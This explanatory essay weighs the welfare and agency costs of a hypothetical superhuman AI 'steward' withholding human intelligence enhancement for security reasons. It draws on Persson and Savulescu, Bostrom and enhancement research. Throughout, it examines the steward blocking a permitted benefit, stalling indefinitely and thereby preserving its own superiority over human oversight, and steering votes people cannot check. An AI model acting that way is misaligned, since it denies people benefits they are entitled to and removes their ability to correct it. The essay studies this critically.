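# Costs of delaying human enhancement weighed against its security risks

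## What is being weighed when human enhancement is delayed?

Human enhancement means raising human capacities above their present level. In the debate about delaying it, the most important capacities are intelligence, memory and judgement, and the delay is one that a very capable AI might cause. No such AI exists, so philosophers, decision theorists and writers on the long-term future work mostly from imagined cases, such as the following.

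In a hypothetical case, an AI looks after humanity. It keeps the peace, controls the laboratories that could make dangerous things, and has earned people's trust over several decades. It has developed a treatment that would turn an average adult into a genius without harming them, and it could offer the treatment to everyone today. But it sees a small chance, say one in a hundred, that somebody among several billion newly brilliant people would cause a disaster from which civilisation could not recover. It proposes to wait fifty years while it builds defences. The AI is honest, and nobody has a better estimate of the risk. Should people want it to wait?

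An AI steward here means an AI that is more capable than people, looks after humanity and controls access to dangerous technology. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" is a similar idea. Both the control and the greater capability matter, because people could develop the enhancement treatment themselves if the AI only gave advice, and they could find its mistakes if it were no more capable than they are.

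Parity is the state in which people can understand, check and, if necessary, overrule the steward using their own abilities. An off switch gives a government authority over the steward but not parity, because the government would have to use it without being able to tell whether the one-in-a-hundred figure is right. In the fifty-year case, the treatment is also the most likely way for people to reach parity, so the steward's proposal prolongs its own superiority, even if its warning is sincere.

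In *New cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, TsviBT (2026) argues for making people more intelligent as soon as possible, because building a safe AI looks too hard for the people now alive. A commenter, Riccardo Zucco, proposed building a safe AI first, then using it to develop enhancement faster and with less danger. Zucco added that people should fear "unaligned" superintelligent humans, meaning powerful minds whose aims are bad for everyone else, much as they fear unaligned AI. An AI that took both of Zucco's points seriously could deliver enhancement but would have a reason to hold it back.

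### Enhancement, tools and security

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, count a technology as enhancement if it improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond what is normal, or gives the person a capability that normal people lack. Pure therapy falls outside the definition, though the boundary is not sharp, since a vaccine protects health by conferring an immunity that nobody has by nature. They also distinguish enhancements from mere tools, such as a calculator, which does the arithmetic for its user but leaves the user's own mathematical ability unchanged.

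An AI steward that answers every question well gives people the products of great intelligence but leaves their own intelligence unchanged, so good answers bring them no closer to parity with it. Some philosophers accept the extended mind thesis, the view that a tool can become part of its user's mind if the two are joined closely enough. Erler and Müller treat it as a possible challenge to the distinction between tools and enhancement. Even if the thesis is true, people would be poorly placed to overrule the steward with a tool that the steward can switch off.

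A security delay withholds or slows enhancement until somebody has dealt with a stated danger to the world at large. It differs from ordinary medical caution, where a regulator holds a device back because it may hurt the patient or fail to work. The danger has to be stated so that people can check whether it has passed. The steward's proposal is incomplete by this test because it only sets a period of fifty years, which could end before anyone has dealt with the danger or long after the danger has passed.

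### Four things a steward could hold back

"Enhancement" covers interventions so different that one policy for all of them would be hard to defend.

Medical advances and longer lives, such as a cure for dementia or thirty more healthy years, would give hardly anyone a new power to destroy, although long lives could have slower political effects if rulers never retire. If these advances are withheld, people will fall ill and die who need not have. Enhancement also overlaps with therapy, so a steward that blocked everything "beyond normal" would block vaccines.

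Mild enhancement keeps people within the existing human range, with a somewhat better memory or a few more points of IQ. Each enhanced person resembles people who already exist, so the individual risk is familiar. But small average gains can make very high ability much more common. If everyone's IQ rose by 7 points, about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread, 15 points on an IQ scale), the average person would hardly notice, but the share of people above 145 would grow about fourfold and the share above 160 between six and seven times. A steward worried about rare, very able wrongdoers therefore has reason to assess even mild enhancement before allowing it.

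Strong enhancement is a gain large enough to turn an average person into a genius, or to take someone beyond any human so far. TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets the target at many people seven standard deviations above the mean, and no higher because TsviBT thinks going further would add unnecessary risk. Only about one person in a trillion is that far above the mean, so we would expect to find nobody at that level among eight billion people. The fifty-year case concerns strong enhancement, where the choice is hardest. A gain of this size is the smallest that might plausibly bring parity, but it would produce minds with no track record, and the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu fear that humanity's moral restraint may not keep up with its powers. Nobody knows whether even seven standard deviations would be enough to check a steward's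 reasoning.

In open-ended self-modification, people alter their own minds and then use the altered minds to design the next change. A strong but fixed enhancement has an endpoint that somebody can test on volunteers. Because self-modification has no endpoint, approving one step gives little assurance about the next, and the changes may affect a person's values as well as their abilities. A steward could reasonably withhold self-modification while releasing everything else. But if the steward kept improving itself, a permanent limit on people would also limit their chance of ever reaching parity with it.

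### Delay and refusal, choice and imposition

A steward that never intends to release the treatment is refusing, and it owes people a different argument from one that intends to release it in fifty years. Justifying a refusal requires a danger that will never go away, while justifying a delay requires only a danger that time, or work done in that time, will reduce. In practice, a delay can amount to a refusal. A fifty-year delay very probably does for a person who is sixty. A delay that is repeatedly extended, for whatever reasons, is stalling, and it can end as a refusal that nobody decided on.

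It also matters who decides. People might hear the steward's warning, debate it, and vote to wait while keeping the right to change their minds, or the steward might simply keep the treatment locked away. The same years are lost either way, but in the second case people also lose the decision. A vote to wait is plausible. TsviBT, who favours the technology, puts public opinion on letting parents make genetic choices for their children at something like 45 to 55 where the aim is to prevent disease, and 30 to 70 where the aim is higher intelligence. These are loose figures from an advocate, but they suggest that many people would choose to wait.

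The more likely and more troubling case lies between these, where people vote to wait because the steward advises it and they cannot check the advice. The vote is real, but it reflects the steward's judgement rather than their own. A majority that chooses to wait also imposes the delay on the minority who would have taken the treatment at once.

### How far the methods have come by late 2026

No current method comes close to the treatment in the fifty-year case. The five main candidates differ in how far along they are and in whom they could help.

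Companies already sell embryo selection. In vitro fertilisation usually yields several embryos; a company scores each one's DNA by adding up many small statistical effects, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer. The American start-up Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of intelligence alongside screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, from November 2026, reports the company's estimate that the top-scoring embryo of ten would average 7.2 IQ points more than a typical one. The estimate comes from a model, not from children born after selection. Nucleus tested the model on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, where it explained about 19% of the differences within families.

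Selecting from a single batch of embryos is a mild enhancement and will remain one, because adding more embryos brings diminishing returns. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a hundred is only 2.51 above it. Ten times as many embryos would therefore raise the company's figure from 7.2 points to just under 12.

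Even the mild claim is disputed. The US advertising watchdog concluded in September 2026 that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions for IQ, height and disease risk, and the company will appeal (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, the geneticist Porneso (2026) estimates that such genetic scores explain about 10% of variation on average across traits, and warns that they are noisier for people of non-European ancestry. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine opposed their clinical use in December 2025, but sales continue. When human institutions try to hold back an enhancement, some people tend to get it anyway, and a steward that controlled the technology could prevent this.

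Editing embryos is at an earlier stage. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing a way to repair disease-causing genes and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. TsviBT expects far more from altering or selecting genomes on a large scale. Existing genetic scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, which means that score and IQ have a correlation above one third. Raising the score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by more than three, or about 50 points. This estimate assumes that a relation found among ordinary people still holds far outside their range, which nobody has checked. According to TsviBT, however, the main obstacle is that biologists do not yet know how to give an engineered cell the chemical marks on its DNA that a healthy embryo needs. Editing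 the brain cells of living adults would avoid that problem, but TsviBT optimistically estimates a maximum gain of two or three standard deviations, because many cells would never receive the edits and the brain's key learning periods are over.

Brain implants have reached late-stage trials as medical devices. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, by Silverman, reported in late November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, whose results can support a later application to sell the device. More than thirty people have taken part in the company's work so far. The implant turns a paralysed person's intended movements into computer commands, but does not increase intelligence. TsviBT estimates that a large effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections to the brain, compared with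 fewer than ten thousand in present implants, and that today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

Drugs seem the least promising route to strong enhancement. TsviBT dismisses "nootropics", substances people take to sharpen their thinking, in a single word and without data. The dismissal rests on a general view that such aids may help people reach their usual best more often but will not raise that best. A more ambitious idea is to find signalling molecules that would reopen a child's capacity to learn in an adult brain, but this is speculative, and TsviBT admits to not having studied it closely.

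Brain emulation, which would run a scanned brain as software, is the furthest off. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. Such a map is still far from a working brain, since it records how many connections run between each pair of neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell, and nobody has yet uploaded even a fly (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). A Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain plans to spend five years collecting data, though there are doubts about whether it is useful or feasible, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). If emulation ever works, it will be the natural route to open-ended self-modification,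 because software can be copied, sped up and tested in altered versions, and its size isn't limited by a skull.

The embryo methods do nothing for anyone already born, and TsviBT estimates that an enhanced child would need 15 to 20 years before doing important work, while Zucco estimates 20 to 25. If a steward held these methods back for fifty years, the first people to benefit would begin their careers about 65 to 75 years from now. Strong enhancement is delayed today mainly because nobody knows how to do it. If a steward solved the technical problem, any further delay would be its decision, and people could fairly ask for its reasons.

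### The two sides of the ledger

The security benefit of delaying human enhancement is a lower chance of catastrophe. Suppose release today carries a risk of one in a hundred, and fifty years of building defences would reduce it to one in a thousand. The delay then lowers the risk by nine in a thousand, and the value of this benefit is that reduction multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. If defences do not improve in those fifty years, the risk at release is still one in a hundred, and the delay has only postponed it.

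On the other side stand three losses. The first is welfare: the illness, the early deaths and the poorer lives of people whom enhancement would have helped. Agency is the second, people's hold over their own future while something else makes the largest decision in it. The third is foreclosure, the loss, during the delay, of the ability ever to reach parity. Written as a sum, delay is worth having when

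(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *W* + *A* + *F*

where *p* and *q* are the chances of catastrophe on release now and on release later, *C* is the badness of the catastrophe, and *W*, *A* and *F* are the losses in welfare, agency and foreclosure, the last already weighted by its probability.

This expression puts everything on one scale, but a person who thinks self-government is a right will not accept that enough safety can make up for losing it. The terms also change differently over time. Lost welfare grows every year, while foreclosure may do no harm for decades and then become total. *C* and *F* are both irreversible losses, so the rule "avoid the irreversible" does not by itself favour either waiting or acting.

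The risk of catastrophe may also count against delay as well as for it. TsviBT guesses that having much more intelligent people in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster by something like a percentage point, because they could deal with dangers that the rest of us can't. If so, delay causes deaths in expectation, and *q* has to include every disaster that enhanced people would have prevented in the meantime. The guess is for a world without a steward. The better a steward guards against those other dangers, the less they count against delay, and the more the outcome depends on the steward.

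## What security risks could enhanced people create?

Delaying enhancement for security reasons is justified only if enhanced people would be dangerous. Persson and Savulescu made the best-known argument that they would be in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), and have revised it several times since. They use "cognitive enhancement" to mean raising abilities such as intelligence and memory. Moral enhancement would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and they hope that drugs or genetic changes can one day strengthen these traits more than upbringing has. They fear that people will become much more intelligent long before their morals improve much.

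Persson and Savulescu argue that cognitive enhancement should not outpace moral enhancement. They reason that it is easier to cause great harm than an equally great benefit, and that science is putting the means to cause mass harm within reach of ever smaller groups and, in time, single individuals. Cognitive enhancement would speed science up. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to be malicious enough to use those means, and nobody yet knows how to improve human morals enough to change that. They conclude that scientific progress is in one respect for the worse until effective moral enhancement exists, and that cognitive enhancement adds to the danger.

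### Is harming easier than helping?

In 2007 a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in a couple of minutes. Persson and Savulescu claimed that almost nobody ever gets to save 32 lives in that time. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, by the bioethicist John Harris (2010), called this claim absurd. Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit in 2009, overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Vaccination takes moments per child, and it has rid the world of smallpox, which killed at least 300 million people.

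Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that opportunities to kill many people are more common than opportunities to save as many. Anyone with a car can drive into a crowd on any day. To save as many people, someone has to be close to an existing threat and able to stop it, as Schuringa was. Spreading smallpox on purpose would be quicker and take less medical knowledge than the campaign against it, which took ten years and had to reach every country.

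They also gave a general reason why doing harm is easier than doing good. A living body is like a house of cards, which stands only while nearly all the cards are in place. Killing a person takes away all the good left in their life, while saving them secures only one of the many conditions on which that good depends. A war could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody can guarantee that such life will continue for ever. Harris had objected that killing a would-be destroyer of the world saves it just as quickly. They replied that the world is then safe only until the next one comes along.

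Persson and Savulescu make the stronger case in this exchange, but their premise that harming is easier than helping supports delay less than it seems to. It compares how much harm and how much good one person can do, while a steward needs to know how much enhancement would add to each. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), on human intelligence amplification (HIA), the enhancement advocate Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) accepts that harming is easier but draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery takes a great deal of knowledge. If good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, extra intelligence should help the good ones more.

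That holds for destructive acts that are already easy, such as attacking someone with a knife, but not for making weapons that are still hard to make. If a malicious person is held back only by lack of skill, greater intelligence could enable them to make such a weapon, and they would then need no further ideas.

### Eight attempts a year

In the mid-twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will gain it, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or attacks on computer systems. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether science is "democratizing Armageddon". That depends on whether anyone finds a "recipe for ruin": simple instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow cheaply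 to do catastrophic damage to humanity.

Nobody knows such a recipe today, but some people would want to use one. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that would kill nearly everyone. Nielsen believes that somebody will probably find a recipe for ruin if discovery continues under present institutions, but admits that this is partly an intuition. Physicists and chemists tend to have a much better sense of what might still be discovered in the physical world than economists, who often find such warnings unconvincing.

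In a large population, even very rare malice matters. Suppose that in any year one person in a billion is willing and able to make a serious attempt to destroy civilisation. Eight billion people would then make about eight attempts a year, or 400 over the steward's fifty years. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a year without any is about one in 3,000. To keep the risk of catastrophe over fifty years down to one in a hundred, defences could let through no more than one attempt in 40,000.

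Enhancement could increase the number of attempted attacks without making anyone more malicious. Suppose only people at least four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence could build a certain weapon. About 250,000 people are that intelligent today, and if one in a billion of them tried each year, there would be an attempt roughly once every 4,000 years. If enhancement raised everyone above that threshold, the same rate would produce eight attempts a year.

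The rate is invented, and nobody has measured the true one. The calculation also assumes that a malicious person lacks only the intelligence to make the weapon. A weapon-maker may also need materials, equipment, money and helpers, all of which leave traces that a guard can look for. But the calculation shows why it isn't enough for the average person to be trustworthy. The treatment in the fifty-year case could improve nearly everybody's life and still lead to catastrophe because of what a few of them do.

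Harris objected that moral enhancement, the proposed remedy, would at best reduce malevolence, and that one remaining malevolent person could still cause a disaster. He is right if a single attempt is enough to end civilisation. A treatment that removed 99% of malice would still leave an average of four attempts over fifty years, and a 98% chance of at least one. If defences stop most attempts, however, the same treatment would cut the remaining risk a hundredfold. Moral enhancement could therefore add a great deal to good defences, but it could not replace them.

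In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from doing forbidden things, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He expects that for any action, however self-defeating, some fraction of humanity will choose it.

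Members of this residual would make the eight attempts a year once they had the means. Strong enhancement might speed up research and so bring the dangerous level of technology closer. But Bostrom's hypothesis has an exception for a world that has left the default condition, and an AI steward comes close to meeting it. A steward that keeps the peace and controls the dangerous laboratories provides much of the policing and coordination that the default condition lacks. Someone who accepts the hypothesis therefore has a stronger reason to hold back enhancement if there is no steward.

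### Catastrophes that enhancement might prevent

The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), found a dilemma in the argument. Biological moral enhancement would require a great deal of new science, and cognitive enhancement is a likely way to get it. Continuing cognitive enhancement would add to the knowledge that could destroy people, but if they stop, they may never develop the moral enhancement that was supposed to save them.

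Fenton also argued that holding back enhancement has catastrophic risks of its own. Her example was climate change, which may be too hard for present scientists, economists and politicians to solve but not for more able ones. If so, a rule that puts human survival first does not automatically favour delay, because delay could also threaten survival.

Part of the disagreement is about how much people stand to gain. Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said that entering it would be almost crazy. On expected value alone, the lottery is worth entering only if the prize exceeds half of everything the player owns, so their conclusion follows if the prize is small. Fenton denied that the prize is small, arguing that people who live with disease, disability or failing crops could gain enormously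 from scientific progress, even if comfortable people in rich countries would gain only a little.

Persson and Savulescu replied to Fenton that their argument rests instead on giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe. This weighting lets such risks outweigh large ordinary benefits more easily, but it does not resolve the climate example, because it would have to apply to catastrophes on both sides. *The current debate* judges their reply largely successful, but notes that it did not answer Fenton's point that moral enhancement depends on the science that cognitive enhancement would accelerate. The paper proposes combining moral and cognitive enhancement.

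Harris was more concerned with the delay. People would have to wait for somebody to perfect moral enhancement, for everyone to receive it, and then for evidence that it had worked. Meanwhile, people would keep dying from causes that faster science might have removed. Some threats to civilisation, such as asteroids and new diseases, also have nothing to do with wickedness. Neither does incompetence, and Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. Cognitive enhancement might make such people competent, but moral enhancement wouldn't. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese add that the same policy would delay moral enhancement itself.

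Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never asked anyone to delay cognitive enhancement. They had called progress worse only "in one respect", and since moral enhancement needs science, pausing cognitive enhancement would hardly be coherent. They asked why people could not have both, with some of the accelerated research going into moral enhancement. As for incompetence, they had said that moral improvement was necessary for safety, so other things could be necessary too.

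The stronger view that critics attributed to Persson and Savulescu had some basis in the 2008 paper. It said that it would be bad for us if scientific knowledge kept growing by traditional means, and worse if cognitive enhancement sped this up. It also spoke of reasons not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future. Persson and Savulescu's *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024) takes a milder position. It stresses accidents and side effects as well as malice, because a complex system has many more ways to go wrong than to go right. It adds that cognitive enhancement may itself be necessary to help people predict the effects of their actions. A steward that withheld the treatment for fifty years could therefore cite their account of the danger without having their support for the policy.

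Fenton and Harris assume that human scientists have to invent the moral treatment, cure the diseases and deflect the asteroids. A steward, as a very capable AI, could do this work while people remained unenhanced, which would remove most of Fenton's dilemma and many of the harms of delay that Harris describes. Delay would still allow any harm that enhanced people would have prevented and the steward would not, either because the steward is less able than they would be in some field or because it has made a mistake that nobody else can see.

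Persson and Savulescu held that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory if anyone develops it. Harris objected that there is no virtue in doing what one must, and that people need the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu replied that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the best people do now, and would be no less free than they are. They may be right about the person who has taken the treatment, but that does not settle who decides what the treatment should aim at. A steward that required moral treatment as a condition of greater intelligence would be choosing everyone's character for them, at a time when nobody could check its choice.

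### Intelligence without wisdom

Persson and Savulescu assume that enhancement could raise people's intelligence without changing their morals. Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that the two are much harder to separate. They say cognitive enhancement aims at a mind that is doing well, which takes more than knowing many facts. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he lacks the practical wisdom to make sensible everyday decisions. Their second example, Matilda, knows how to live well only because she accepted a columnist's advice, and she lacks deep understanding because she never asked why it might be true. They report that nearly everyone who writes about wisdom considers it incompatible with wickedness. On that view, an enhancement that made people wiser would also make them morally better.

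Many philosophers believe that emotions contain judgements. Being grateful partly means judging that somebody has done you a favour, and being angry partly means judging that somebody has wronged you. If they are right, a treatment that improved people's moral emotions would also have to improve some of their thinking.

This describes a good enhancement, and a real one might do much less. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), TsviBT points out that traits that are hard to measure are also hard to increase, and that IQ is fairly easy to measure. One reader added that nobody has a comparable test for wisdom. TsviBT illustrates the danger with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. Not much would go wrong if the child also gained an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be disastrous.

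Carter and Gordon's practical advice is more useful to a steward than their theory. They would drop the labels "cognitive" and "moral" and ask how well each enhancement works, what else it changes, whether it would lead people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it would add to the risk of destructive technology. A steward that did this might release a treatment that steadied people's judgement but hold back one that only made them faster at engineering. Persson and Savulescu could accept much of this, but they would still have doubts about motivation, because people often know what is right and fail to do it.

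### Would cleverer people make AI more dangerous?

TsviBT is most concerned about a catastrophe caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. TsviBT's two posts list reasons why a large increase in human intelligence, some 30 to 50 IQ points, might lower or raise this risk. They assume that alignment, the problem of giving an AI aims that are good for people, is extremely difficult, and that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first.

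They also assume open access. TsviBT thinks that giving the technology only to good people would be mostly unworkable and ethically very doubtful, and expects that trying would cause justified conflict. Parents already use embryo screening to avoid disease, which gives society a strong interest in equal access. Assuming open access also makes an advocate's case harder to prove, because the advocate can't assume that the extra intelligence will go to people of good character. A steward that controlled the technology could be selective in a way that TsviBT thinks governments could not, but the ethical objection would remain.

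*HIA and X-risk part 1* uses a reversal test to argue that raising human intelligence would probably make humanity safer. Few people think lowering it would, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. More intelligence should also bring more abundance, and a society whose own geniuses are curing cancer has less reason to risk building AGI. If everyone has access to enhancement, the majority who want dangerous research to stop become better at restraining the minority who don't. Smarter AI researchers might also see the danger sooner, and others would find it harder to dismiss a warning from people who were obviously more able than themselves.

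The harms depend on which activities greater intelligence speeds up most. TsviBT distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new theory. Intelligence would speed up Blue research more because it depends more on difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate because people can do it with ordinary computers and conversation. Regulation depends more on explaining, persuading and negotiating, which take time however clever people are. Past some point, research could advance too quickly for regulators to keep up.

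Human enhancement might speed up alignment research less than it speeds up research into making AI more capable. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments in parallel and combine the results, while alignment researchers often have to understand one constraint before they know where to look for the next. Even an equal speed-up would not help if alignment research was already behind.

Enhanced people could also cause harm themselves. Early adopters of a controversial technology may be unusually reckless or contemptuous of rules. They might form a close community that shares the same mistakes, and society might trust them too much. Disputes over who should have the technology could distract governments from other problems. Such disruption also weakens the reversal test. Even if the present level of intelligence isn't special in the long run, existing laws and institutions have adapted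 to it, and a sudden jump could leave them behind.

TsviBT still expects amplification to reduce the risk, while admitting that some of the harms are concerning. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* gave a reason to be less hopeful. Millions of people already have IQs above 145 (the commenter first said 11 million, and later estimates ranged from 1 to 7.5 million), yet almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. Intelligence may therefore do little for strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and act on them. If so, enhancement would speed up research without making people better at deciding which research to avoid. The evidence is only suggestive, since able people may have other reasons for not working on AI risk, but it bears directly on the benefits TsviBT expects from foresight.

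### Changes that nobody intends

An enhanced person could also become dangerous by accident, if the treatment changed more than intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom TsviBT cites as a leading supporter of intelligence amplification, has warned that the brain is very hard to upgrade. Each part evolved to work with the others as they are, so an apparent improvement to one part can upset the balance of the whole.

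His example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and lack the normal fear of strangers. They often talk early and fluently, yet some never learn basic arithmetic. The back of their cerebral cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are not, and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon argues that this gives signals from the frontal lobes too much weight. If he is right, enlarging a healthy person's frontal lobes might change whom that person trusts as well as how well they think. His explanation is disputable, since these children may speak well because speech is the skill they can practise, although practice would hardly explain their lack of fear.

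Yudkowsky thinks the danger grows with each change. A brain might tolerate four alterations and break down at the fifth because the earlier ones had used up its capacity to adapt. Some forms of madness might take years to appear. A person's values might also shift gradually without the person noticing, because they would judge any shift by their already altered values.

There are good reasons to doubt general pessimism about enhancement. Evolution selected brains for raising children where food was scarce and heads had to fit through the birth canal, so an improvement that needs more energy or a larger skull may be safe today. Brains also adapt well after injury. Values change in ordinary life too, and people are usually glad of it. But ordinary changes take people in different directions, and they have friends who can tell them that something is wrong. If billions of people took the same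 treatment, it might shift them all in the same direction, leaving few unaltered people to notice.

*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes how enhancement might weaken what normally stops people from hurting others. Enhanced people might become so different that they could no longer sympathise with the unenhanced, or a ruthless businessman might deliberately suppress his altruism to be more efficient.

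A small loss of sympathy could have a large effect and still escape detection. Suppose a treatment raised the yearly rate of serious attempts from one in a billion people to two. In a population of eight billion, the expected number would double from eight to sixteen a year. But in a trial that followed 10,000 volunteers for ten years, the expected number would be 0.0001 at the old rate and 0.0002 at the new one, so there would almost certainly be no attempts in either case. The steward could not test directly for what it feared most, and would have to rely on indirect signs, such as scores on empathy tests, without knowing how well they predict extremely rare acts.

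### Which risks remain with a steward on guard?

In the fifty-year case, an aligned AI is already guarding against threats, whereas most of these arguments are about a world without such protection. The fair comparison is therefore between withholding the treatment and releasing it under the AI's protection.

The steward could probably deal with most rival AIs while letting people have the treatment. Red research needs large data centres, whose power use, heat and chips are easy to detect. Blue research is harder to watch, and enhanced people would make the most difference there. A new theory might let a small group build a powerful AI on modest machines. That AI would still start with far fewer resources than the steward, so the main danger would be a discovery that let it catch up very quickly.

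The steward could guard against some new weapons, but perhaps not all, by controlling materials, watching for attempts and preparing defences in advance. Nielsen notes that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings, since a disease that devastates one population may not harm another that is immune. But there may also be "dominant" recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever precautions people take. The only protection then is to keep anyone from finding the recipe. Withholding enhancement would make discovery less likely, but so would restricting certain lines of research, which would leave people free to become more intelligent. Either kind of protection would require sacrifices, and Rees, whom Harris quotes, doubted that civilisation could protect itself without giving up too much privacy, diversity and individualism.

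Violent conflict between enhanced and unenhanced people would be easier to contain, because the steward already keeps the peace. The steward could also narrow the gap between the two groups by offering the treatment to everyone. Some people would refuse it, and they might feel that they no longer had a say in their own future. This would be a serious political problem, but the steward could work on it without denying the treatment to everyone else.

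Value drift is the steward's best reason to delay enhancement. Guards can intercept an attack, but people whose values have changed may do nothing that guards would recognise as an attack. If these people became a majority, they could lawfully vote for a world that their former selves would have hated. Because the danger comes from the treatment itself, releasing it more slowly does protect people, provided that someone uses the time to study those who have already taken it. This reason applies only to treatments that alter the brain deeply, and only while they are being tested. It would not justify withholding a cure for dementia or delaying every treatment by a fixed fifty years.

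The steward itself creates another risk, because a group of enhanced people might find a flaw in it and take control of it, or switch off the defences on which everyone else relied. Nielsen argues that even an entirely obedient AI would be dangerous, because it would give enormous power to whoever commanded it. People with modest enhancements would have little chance of subverting an AI still far more capable than they were, but people close to parity with it might succeed, because anyone able to overrule a mistaken steward could also overrule one that was right. The steward can therefore release mild enhancement under guard with some confidence, but its security case for delay becomes stronger as people come closer to being able to check it.

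## What does delay cost in lives and welfare?

If a steward withholds enhancement for fifty years, billions of people will live worse or shorter lives than they could have. This lost welfare, *W* in the earlier sum, is the easiest of the three losses to quantify. Its size depends mostly on whether the steward withholds medicine as well as intelligence.

### A model made for AI

Bostrom (2026) offers a useful model of this choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper about AI rather than enhancement. He asks when people should launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if it might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The patient may die during the operation, but may also die of the condition while waiting for a better surgeon.

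The model's four main terms are the yearly death rate before the launch (*m*₀) and after a successful one (*m*₁), and the quality of life before (*q*₀) and after (*q*₁). If the death rate stays constant at *m*, people live another 1/*m* years on average. Bostrom puts this at 40 years without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine would give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average.

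If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching is better for people alive today as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below

1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If quality of life did not improve, the limit would be 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise have. The limit depends heavily on how much life people gain. If a successful launch gave them 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if those years were also twice as good.

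Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is just over nine years. A long delay is worthwhile only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If the risk falls very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it falls very slowly, waiting longer achieves too little.

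The model assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 per year, which makes short delays look deadlier than they are. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths in the coming year. The actual figure, which Bostrom also cites, is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. People do have roughly 40 years left on average, but most will die late in that period rather than at an even rate. The model therefore overstates the lives lost in a one-year delay about threefold.

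### Fifty years without enhancement

Bostrom does not apply his model to human enhancement, and the adaptation below is not his. Suppose that enhancement would make life twice as good, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that a delay of *T* years would remove the risk completely. If the steward releases the treatment now, each person has a chance of 1 − *p* of a full enhanced life. If it waits, people live ordinary lives for up to *T* years, and those who are still alive then get the treatment safely. Waiting is better for people alive today if

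*p* > (1 − e^(−*m*₀*T*)) × (1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀))

The left-hand bracket is the chance of dying before the treatment arrives, and the right-hand bracket is Bostrom's limit for the choice between now and never.

Suppose the steward withholds enhancement but supplies the best possible medicine, so people can expect to live 1,400 more years whether or not they are enhanced. The death rates cancel out, and the formula becomes (1 − e^(−*mT*)) × (1 − *q*₀/*q*₁). Only 3.5% of people would die during the fifty years. A delay would be worthwhile if the present risk of catastrophe were above about 1.8%.

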